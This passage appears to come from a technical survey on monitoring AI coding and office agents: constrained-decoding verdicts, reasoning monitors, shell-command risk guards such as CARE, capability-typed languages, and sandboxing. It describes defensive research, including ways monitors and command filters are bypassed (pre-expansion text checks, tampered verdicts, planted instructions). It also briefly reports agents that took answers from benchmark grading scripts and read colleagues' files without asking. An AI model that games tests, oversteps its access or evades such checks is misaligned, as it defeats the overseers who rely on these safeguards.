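The wrapper can use constrained decoding to hold the model to the three decision words. Suppose the model's vocabulary has DENY as a single token but splits ALLOW into AL and LOW, and ESCALATE into ESC and ALATE. The model computes a probability for every possible next token. With invented numbers, the first step might look like this:

| Next token | Model's probability | Can it begin a verdict? | Probability after masking |
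|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.50 | No | 0 |
| DENY | 0.20 | Yes | 0.50 |
| AL | 0.15 | Yes | 0.375 |
| ESC | 0.05 | Yes | 0.125 |
| All others | 0.10 | No | 0 |

The software sets the probability of every unsuitable token to zero. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.40, so that they add up to 1 again, and then picks a token. If it picks AL, only LOW can come next, so LOW gets a probability of 1 regardless of the probability the model assigned it. Only the marker that ends the answer can follow LOW.

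In symbols, if P(s) is the model's probability for token s, and Z is the total probability of all tokens that fit the grammar at that step, the new probability is

P′(s) = P(s) / Z if s fits, and 0 if it does not.

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) extends this to whole answers. The probability of a valid answer becomes its original probability divided by the product of the Z values at each step. Z is never more than 1, so if the grammar includes the correct answer, the constraint can't make that answer less likely. If DENY is correct in the example, its probability rises from 0.20 to 0.50.

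This proof counts an answer that a program can't extract as wrong. That is reasonable for a maths test, but a guard that fails closed treats such an answer as a refusal. Suppose the model favoured AL because it was about to write "ALARM: new supplier", and after AL it gives ARM a probability of 0.9 and LOW only 0.1. Without the constraint, the model writes ALLOW 1.5% of the time, and the guard treats the alarm, like any other prose, as a refusal. With the constraint, every AL has to become ALLOW, even when it would have begun a warning, so the model approves the payment 37.5% of the time.

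*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes the general problem that masking checks only the next token, not where it leads. If the software could instead discard whole invalid answers and keep the relative probabilities of the rest, ALLOW would get about 5.7% in this example, assuming that ESC always continues to ESCALATE. Doing this exactly is impractical for long outputs but easy for three words. It also helps to choose words that are single tokens and to tell the model which words to use. Lee and colleagues left out the case where a grammar is used but the prompt doesn't mention the format, because it produced incoherent text. The wrapper can also record Z. A value of 0.40 means the model gave most of its probability to something other than a verdict, which would justify changing an ALLOW to ESCALATE.

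Constrained decoding guarantees the form of a finished answer if the software actually applies it. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* found that Gemini 3 Flash accepted the setting for JSON output but returned ordinary prose without reporting an error. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the constraint raised the share of valid answers from 55.7% to 92.2%. The guard therefore has to parse the verdict even if the provider promises a valid one.

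Enforcing an output format doesn't make a monitor's judgement correct. gpt-oss-safeguard supports enforced formats, but in OpenAI's test with several policies at once, the larger model got every label right in only 46.3% of cases. Enforcing an unfamiliar format can also make a model stop working on the problem. When Lee and colleagues forced GPT-5.4 nano to answer maths questions in XML, a notation that puts tags around each part of a text, its accuracy fell by 59 percentage points. It filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Enforcing JSON didn't cause a comparable drop.

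Constrained decoding also does not protect the verdict after the model has written it. Faulty or hostile software between the monitor and the guard could change DENY to ALLOW, and the result would still fit the grammar. The wrapper's signature is meant to expose such a change.

### Does a fixed format make a model judge worse?

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested five models of the time on reasoning tasks, such as school maths problems and joining the last letters of several words. Stricter formats usually gave lower scores. On the maths problems, Llama 3 8B scored 75.1% in free text and 48.9% when the prompt specified a JSON schema. On classification tasks, however, JSON often did as well as free text or better, for example when a model had to choose among 49 diagnoses. A monitor's verdict is a classification too, but reaching it may take several steps of reasoning.

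Part of the damage came from the order of the fields. On the last-letter task, every JSON reply from GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reason, so the reasoning could not inform the answer.

Kurt, who works for a company that develops constrained decoding, objected that the prompts weren't comparable. One of the JSON prompts told the model to use a tool without mentioning JSON or the fields to fill in. Kurt rewrote the prompts and repeated three of the tasks with Llama 3 8B. Constrained answers scored 78% against 77% for unconstrained answers on school maths, 77% against 73% on last letters, and 44% against 41% on tracking shuffled objects. His company has an interest in this result, but later research supports the complaint about prompts.

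Lee and colleagues separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. They gave six open models maths, science and logic questions in four formats. Average accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when the software also enforced it, so most of the loss came from the request. Answering freely first and reformatting in a second step significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two. Three newer closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost almost nothing when the prompt asked for a format. These models also date from 2025 or earlier, so the problem may be even smaller for current ones.

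Nguyen and colleagues also held the prompt and the reasoning fixed, and found that the constraint helped. On the last-letter task, Qwen3.5-9B improved from 86.8% to 89.9% when the software restricted the final answer to four letters. Forcing a model to reason in a particular way was less reliable. Making answers begin with "Let's think step by step" generally helped, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on competition maths by 6.6%.

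#### Reasoning first, then a constrained answer

Theory also supports letting a monitor reason before it answers. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh et al., 2025) shows that a model that may output only one of a finite set of answers can solve only a limited class of problems, because it has few steps in which to compute. Deciding whether a chain of links leads from one point in a network to another is probably outside this class. A monitor faces the same problem when it checks whether data from a private file could have reached an outgoing message through a series of copies. The result concerns inputs of unlimited size, so it doesn't mean that a monitor will fail on a chain of three files.

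Their system, CRANE, lets the model write freely until it produces a marker such as `<<`, enforces the grammar until the closing marker, and then lets it write freely again. They tested it on GSM-Symbolic, a set of maths problems with variables in place of numbers, and on FOLIO, where the model translates statements into formal logic. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task and model | Constrained throughout | Free reasoning, free answer | Free reasoning, constrained answer |
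|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29 | 29 | 38 |
| GSM-Symbolic, QwQ-32B | 38 | 43 | 46 |
| FOLIO, Qwen2.5-7B | 37 | 37 | 42 |
| FOLIO, Llama 3.1 8B | 39 | 32 | 46 |

The combination did best in all four rows. On FOLIO, the fully constrained version could still reason inside comments, so the gain there doesn't come only from allowing reasoning. A monitor should switch modes once and then stop, because CRANE's repeated switching could leave several constrained answers in one reply. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler design in which the model reasons freely until a trigger token and then switches to the fixed format.

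Small models may still struggle with a required format. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that for models with fewer than three billion parameters, producing the format can take up a material part of the effort, and warns that an answer can fit the schema but be wrong. This matters because developers often choose small models as monitors to save time and money.

#### Why maths scores don't settle it for monitors

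Evidence from judging tasks is more mixed. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges were generally less consistent on easy comparisons when they gave a verdict without an explanation. On hard comparisons, weaker models did worse without an explanation, but some of the best models did as well or slightly better.

The experiment by Chegini and colleagues comes closest to a monitor's real job. They trained Llama 3 8B to classify text as safe or unsafe, with and without reasoning first. Reasoning improved overall accuracy, but at its normal setting the reasoning version also flagged 15.3% of safe texts. When they tightened the threshold so that it flagged at most 1% of safe texts, it caught only 13.8% of unsafe texts, compared with 40.0% for the version that didn't reason. Reasoning had made the model overconfident. In one case, its estimate that a safe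 text was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned, and no threshold can separate such errors from correct answers. Combining the scores from both versions recovered the strengths of each. Both versions chose from the same fixed labels, so the drop in detection was due to reasoning rather than the format.

The figures Anthropic reports for auto mode seem to support the use of reasoning, but they are inconclusive. The one-token stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of real overeager ones. Adding the reasoning stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic tuned the one-token stage to block too much, so the two sets of figures reflect different thresholds as well as different methods.

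For now, the office agent's monitor could reason freely and then be constrained to answer with one of the three words. The wrapper could record the probabilities of those words before and after the reasoning. If cost matters, a quick check could run first, as in auto mode. OpenAI does something similar in areas such as biology, where small, fast classifiers select the content that its reasoning model reviews.

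A decisive test would give one current model the same logged agent requests, with otherwise identical prompts, under four conditions: with or without reasoning, and with the final word either enforced or only requested. Researchers would set each condition's threshold so that the guard stopped the same share of harmless requests, perhaps 0.4%, and then count the harmful requests that got through. Malformed answers would count as refusals, as they do for the guard. Researchers would also run each request several times to measure how often the verdict flips.

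The test would need many more harmful cases than Anthropic's 52. By the standard formula, it would need about 370 harmful requests per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the miss rate from 17% to 10%, though fewer might be enough because the monitor would judge the same requests in every condition. It would also need about 10,000 harmless requests, because even that many would produce only 40 false alarms at a 0.4% false-alarm rate. If enforcing the final word did not change the miss rate, developers could enforce it everywhere and choose between quick and reasoned verdicts on cost and accuracy alone.

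## Whether shell commands and program code can be given a checkable form

The office agent chooses one of 40 invoices, but a coding agent writes programs. A single request might search a folder, edit a file and run the tests, and nobody can list all such requests in advance. Coding agents are therefore a hard case for all four views. A grammar that covers everything a programmer might type is the grammar of a whole programming language. Approving a program's exact text doesn't determine what it will do when run, and a program can't be written in a few bits. A monitor that judges meaning must first work out the program's effects.

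Many of these requests go through the Bash shell. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) recorded Claude Code running with two open models on five benchmarks. Bash accounted for 53% to 80% of tool calls on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and 51% to 88% on DABStep, a data-analysis benchmark. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repairs, the agents divided their calls more evenly between Bash and separate tools for reading, searching and editing files.

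### What a line of shell text leaves open

This harmless command lists text files:

```
ls $FOLDER/*.txt
```

Before `ls` starts, the shell replaces `$FOLDER` with a value from the environment, a set of named settings that programs inherit. It then replaces the pattern with the names of all matching files and searches a series of folders for a program called `ls`. If `$FOLDER` is `reports` and that folder holds two text files, `ls` receives the names `reports/april.txt` and `reports/may.txt`. Tomorrow the same text might produce three names or refer to another folder. Its hash would be the same, so an approval bound to the text would still apply even though the action had changed.

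A text filter reads the characters before the shell makes any of these replacements, so the command it checks can differ from the one the shell runs. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) reports a survey that found this mismatch in the command filters of ten agents. *ParseGap* (2026) covers eight production coding agents, all of which pass approved command text to a system shell.

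An application can bypass the shell by starting the program itself and giving it a list of arguments. Here are two requests to list a file, one as shell text and one as a list:

```
ls -l April report

["ls", "-l", "--", "April report"]
```

A shell splits the text at the spaces, so `ls` looks for two files, `April` and `report`. With the list, `ls` receives one file name that contains a space. Nothing expands the list, so a star or a dollar sign in it would be an ordinary character. The two dashes mark everything after them as file names, so `ls` doesn't treat a name that begins with a dash as an option. The monitor's check could still be based on a different `ls` program or starting folder from the executor's, but the request can specify both in full.

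### Five options

Developers can give an agent more or less freedom, and each choice changes what a monitor can establish in advance.

| Option | What is settled before the action | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed typed tools | The operation and the type of every value | Anything nobody has written a tool for |
| Argument lists | Which program starts, and with which arguments | Pipes, loops and file patterns within a request |
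| A restricted language | Which files, tools and data the code can reach | Outside programs, or the guarantee when it uses them |
| Static analysis of full shell | Probable effects, where the analyser has a description of each command | Harmless commands that the analyser refuses |
| Isolation | The limits of any damage, without reading the command | Work that has to reach beyond those limits |

### How much work fits into typed tools

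In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) measured what agents lose when they have only typed tools. They tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 174 tasks in a simulated software company (TheAgentCompany) and on 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law (APEX-Agents). The table gives average scores in percent, with partial credit for unfinished tasks.

| What the agent could use | Software company, Opus 4.8 | Software company, GPT-5.5 | Professional tasks, Opus 4.8 | Professional tasks, GPT-5.5 |
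|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed tools | 44.9 | 45.3 | 41.1 | 39.8 |
| Restricted Python that calls typed tools | 52.9 | 45.1 | 40.1 | 37.8 |
| Bash | 69.4 | 67.1 | 48.5 | 44.6 |
| Bash and typed tools | 67.2 | 66.3 | 47.2 | 45.5 |

Agents used fewer tokens with Bash than with typed tools, and scored about 25 points higher on the software-company tasks and six points higher on the professional tasks. Restricted Python, which allows loops and combined calls, closed only 3.5 points of the gap on the software-company tasks and none of it on the professional tasks. The inability to combine calls with typed tools therefore explains little of the gap.

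The choice of tools probably explains more. Mak and colleagues wrote the software company's 60 typed tools themselves, and none of these could run a program in the workspace, so an agent couldn't test its own code. The gap was widest in software engineering. A typed tool for running tests might close part of it, but the tests would execute code that the agent had just written, so their effects would not be simple to check even though the request to run them would be.

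Mak and colleagues didn't measure harm, but they saw some misbehaviour during development. Agents with a shell took answers from the benchmark's public grading scripts and read files about simulated colleagues instead of asking them. The researchers blocked both shortcuts before the reported runs.

How much a shell helps also depends on the model. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared Bash alone with a full set of tools that included Bash. With Bash alone, the largest Nemotron-3 model scored 3.6 points higher on software repairs and 5.6 points higher on command-line tasks, at lower cost. The smallest scored 15.0 and 10.1 points lower, partly because it kept calling tools it no longer had.

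When Mistral Medium 3.5 had every tool, it still used Bash for 40% of its actions on software repairs and 72% on command-line tasks. These shares don't measure how much of the work needs a shell. In *Agentic Repository Mining* (2026), the most frequent shell commands read files, searched folders or inspected a project's history, all of which typed tools could do. But a task can depend on one command that has no typed equivalent.

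If agents had to send commands as argument lists, they could still run outside programs, but they would have to split most of their requests into separate calls, which would take extra steps. When Mak and colleagues' agents had only Bash, 94% of their shell calls at the software company and 97% on the professional tasks used pipes, loops, several lines or similar features. An argument list is also of little use to a monitor when the program it names is an interpreter, because the name of a script doesn't reveal what the script does. In Yuan and colleagues' traces, one model ran Python in more than a third of its Bash commands on DABStep.

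### Languages that limit what code can reach

An agent can write whole programs in a restricted language that a compiler checks before they run. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, TACIT, built on a safe subset of the programming language Scala. Code in TACIT can access something, such as a folder or a website, only if it has the right capability, which is a value in the program that grants that access. The compiler records in each function's type which capabilities the function uses.

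TACIT puts the contents of secret files in a wrapper. Agent code can apply a function to the contents only if the function uses no capabilities, and the result stays wrapped:

```
secret.map(text => text.length)        // accepted
secret.map(text => file.write(text))   // rejected
```

Counting the characters needs no access to anything else. Writing them to a file needs a capability for that file, so the compiler rejects the second line and none of the program runs. To summarise a secret document, the agent can pass the wrapped text to a separate trusted model and get a wrapped summary back. The agent never receives the text, but the user can read the summary.

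Odersky and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5 in 131 trials each, most of them with planted instructions. Without the wrapper, secrets appeared in Claude's output in two trials and in MiniMax's in 11, but none appeared in either agent's output when the wrapper was used. The agents still completed 99% and 90% of their legitimate tasks with the wrapper.

Writing Scala did not lower the agents' scores much on other benchmarks. In simulated customer service, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 points higher than with ordinary tool calls. MiniMax solved 41.7% of 300 software repair tasks when it wrote Scala and 43.3% when it did not, a difference of five tasks. On AgentDojo, TACIT blocked all but one of the planted instructions and completed tasks at a rate comparable to that of CaMeL, which also has the model write its plan in a restricted language.

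The agents could still start outside programs through TACIT, so the software result doesn't show that a fully checked language is enough for programming. The compiler's guarantee doesn't cover those programs once they run, and protection then depends on the list of permitted commands. TACIT also doesn't prevent code from revealing a bit through how long it runs, and it can't detect whether a permitted action is a mistake.

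Related designs check generated code against the program around it. In *LACUNA* (2026), a developer leaves a gap in a program and states the type of value that belongs there. The model writes code to fill the gap, and the compiler checks the code against that type and the variables available there before any of it runs. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) also puts the agent's code and the surrounding program under one type system. It suggests adding linear types, which limit how often code may use a value and so could express an approval that works only once.

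### CARE: judging a shell command before it runs

Other researchers leave the agent its full shell and try to predict what each command will do. *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (2019) shows that the shell's complicated rules can be formalized, but most effects come from the programs that the shell starts. *Caruca* (2025) describes a tool called Shseer that analyses a script's effects on files but needs a complete specification of every command in the script. Caruca derives such specifications by running commands and recording what they change. Even with perfect specifications, no procedure could predict the effects of every possible script.

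*CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) only estimates a command's risk. Its guard first rewrites the command in a plainer standard form, without running it, and keeps the original for comparison. The bashlex parser then builds a tree of the command's programs, arguments and connections. If the parser fails and the text contains strong signs of danger, CARE refuses the command.

Next, CARE assigns four scores between 0 and 1. The score for meaning depends on the program and its options, so reading a file scores lower than deleting one. The path score depends on where the command acts. To work this out, CARE expands the user's home folder and follows links between files. It treats reading a system file as routine and writing to one as risky, but counts any access to passwords or keys as dangerous. The pattern score comes from 139 rules, most of them based on public catalogues of attacks,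 and the structure score reflects suspicious syntax. CARE combines them as

score = 0.3 × meaning + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure.

CARE allows a command that scores below 0.15 and refuses one that scores 0.35 or more. A command with 0.6 for meaning and zero for everything else gets 0.18, which falls in between. CARE refuses a command in this range outright if one of its signals is strong enough, for example if the command writes to a protected path. Otherwise it sends the command and the evidence to a language model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, which returns "allow" or "deny" and should deny when uncertain.

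The main test contained 220 dangerous and 329 safe commands. The dangerous ones came mostly from two public collections of attacks, and the safe ones mostly from a collection of everyday commands with English descriptions. Liu and colleagues tuned CARE on 1,313 other commands and kept variants of the same template out of the test.

| Guard | Dangerous commands stopped | Safe commands stopped | Average delay |
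|---|---|---|---|
| 22 text patterns | 17.27% | 0.00% | 0.01 ms |
| Language model alone | 67.27% | 11.25% | 45.90 ms |
| CARE without its language model | 75.91% | 1.82% | 0.34 ms |
| CARE | 75.91% | 0.91% | 2.32 ms |

CARE consulted the model about 23 of the 549 commands. Consulting it cut false alarms from six to three and let through no dangerous command that the rules had stopped, but a difference of three cases is too small to establish an advantage. Most commands took a fraction of a millisecond to check, but the slowest 1% took 50 milliseconds or more. In a separate test of 300 harmless tasks, CARE refused one command, and the share of completed tasks fell from 57.33% to 57.00%.

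When Liu and colleagues removed CARE's structural analysis, detection fell by less than three points. It fell by 23 points when they removed the path score and by 34 when they removed the score for meaning. Most of CARE's detection therefore came from information about what commands do and where they act.

It missed 53 of the 220 dangerous commands. A stricter threshold would have caught almost 97% of them but would have stopped 23% of the safe ones. False alarms also rose to between 8% and 13% on other sets of safe commands, including some designed to look dangerous.

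In a test of actual harm, CARE stopped more commands without its language model. Liu and colleagues had Qwen3-Coder-30B write 600 commands with harmful aims and ran them in a container, a closed-off environment. Without a guard, 74.83% ran successfully. CARE reduced this to 52.50%, and its rules alone reduced it to 37.33%. The full version did worse because the language model allowed borderline commands that the rules would have stopped. That model was also Qwen3-Coder-30B, which may have been a poor judge of commands it had written itself. For an agent that might be hostile, the version without a language model looks safer.

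CARE judges one command at a time and doesn't receive the user's request or the agent's earlier steps, so it can't detect harm that builds up over several commands. Files can also change between the check and when the command runs. CARE's parser is separate from the shell's, so it is open to Sassaman and colleagues' objection to monitors that imitate the program they protect. Liu and colleagues recommend using CARE alongside isolation.

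### Isolation instead of prediction

Isolation restricts what a running program can reach, whatever its text looks like. A coding agent might have access to one project folder and no network. A misread command could still damage the project, but it couldn't reach the user's other files as long as the isolation held.

The restrictions can come from the operating system, a container or a microVM (a small virtual machine with its own operating system). *Sandlock* (2026) points out that containers and microVMs take work to set up and add a delay that users notice when an agent runs many short commands. Sandlock instead uses rules built into Linux. It can also inspect the real argument list when a program starts, after the shell has expanded all variables and wildcards. For `ls $FOLDER/*.txt`, a rule would receive the actual file names, so nobody would have to predict them. But by then, earlier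 commands in the same request may already have run.

Another approach is to undo damage. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) describes a system that copies the agent's files before the agent runs a command that may change them, and restores the copy if the command reports an error. This helps when an installation fails, but if a command deletes the wrong folder without reporting an error, the system keeps the change and discards the copy.

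*SideKernel* (2026) reports, on anecdotal evidence, that most users of coding agents run no sandbox. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) lists Gemini CLI, Aider and OpenCode among the agents that run commands directly in the user's shell, and finds no agreed standard for isolation.

Isolation interferes little with work that stays inside the project folder. But installing software requires network access, and publishing code or paying an invoice has to affect the outside world. Developers could give the agent an ordinary shell inside the isolated area and require a typed request for anything that leaves it. The guard wouldn't have to parse every command the agent used to write a program, but someone would still have to judge the finished program before anyone relied on it. Mak and colleagues recommend Bash where developers can isolate it, and restricted programs that call typed tools where security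 rules require a fixed list of actions.

### Measuring work and harm together

These studies don't yet show which option is best. Mak and colleagues measured completed work but not harm, Liu and colleagues compared guards for a single interface, and Odersky and colleagues measured leaks and programming ability on different tasks.

A better experiment would give one current model the same tasks under each option. Each task would have an ordinary version and one with an opportunity for harm, such as a vague instruction to clean up a folder that also holds a colleague's work. The people writing the typed tools would know the kind of job but not the test tasks, because tools made to fit the test would look more capable than they are. Researchers would test every other option with and without isolation, since it can be combined with any of them.

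They would then count completed tasks and harmful results by inspecting the final files, accounts and messages. They couldn't rely on the monitor's verdicts alone, because the experiment also has to measure the harm the monitor misses. They would also record wrongly refused requests and the hours developers spent on tools and policies.

If an isolated shell prevented as much harm as typed tools and kept its 25-point lead at the software company, there would be little reason to restrict the language used inside it. If most of the remaining harm passed through permitted exits, such as publishing code or sending messages, developers should focus on typed requests at those exits. If typed tools that included a way to run tests completed nearly as many tasks as Bash, an incomplete set of tools would explain most of the loss that Mak and colleagues measured.
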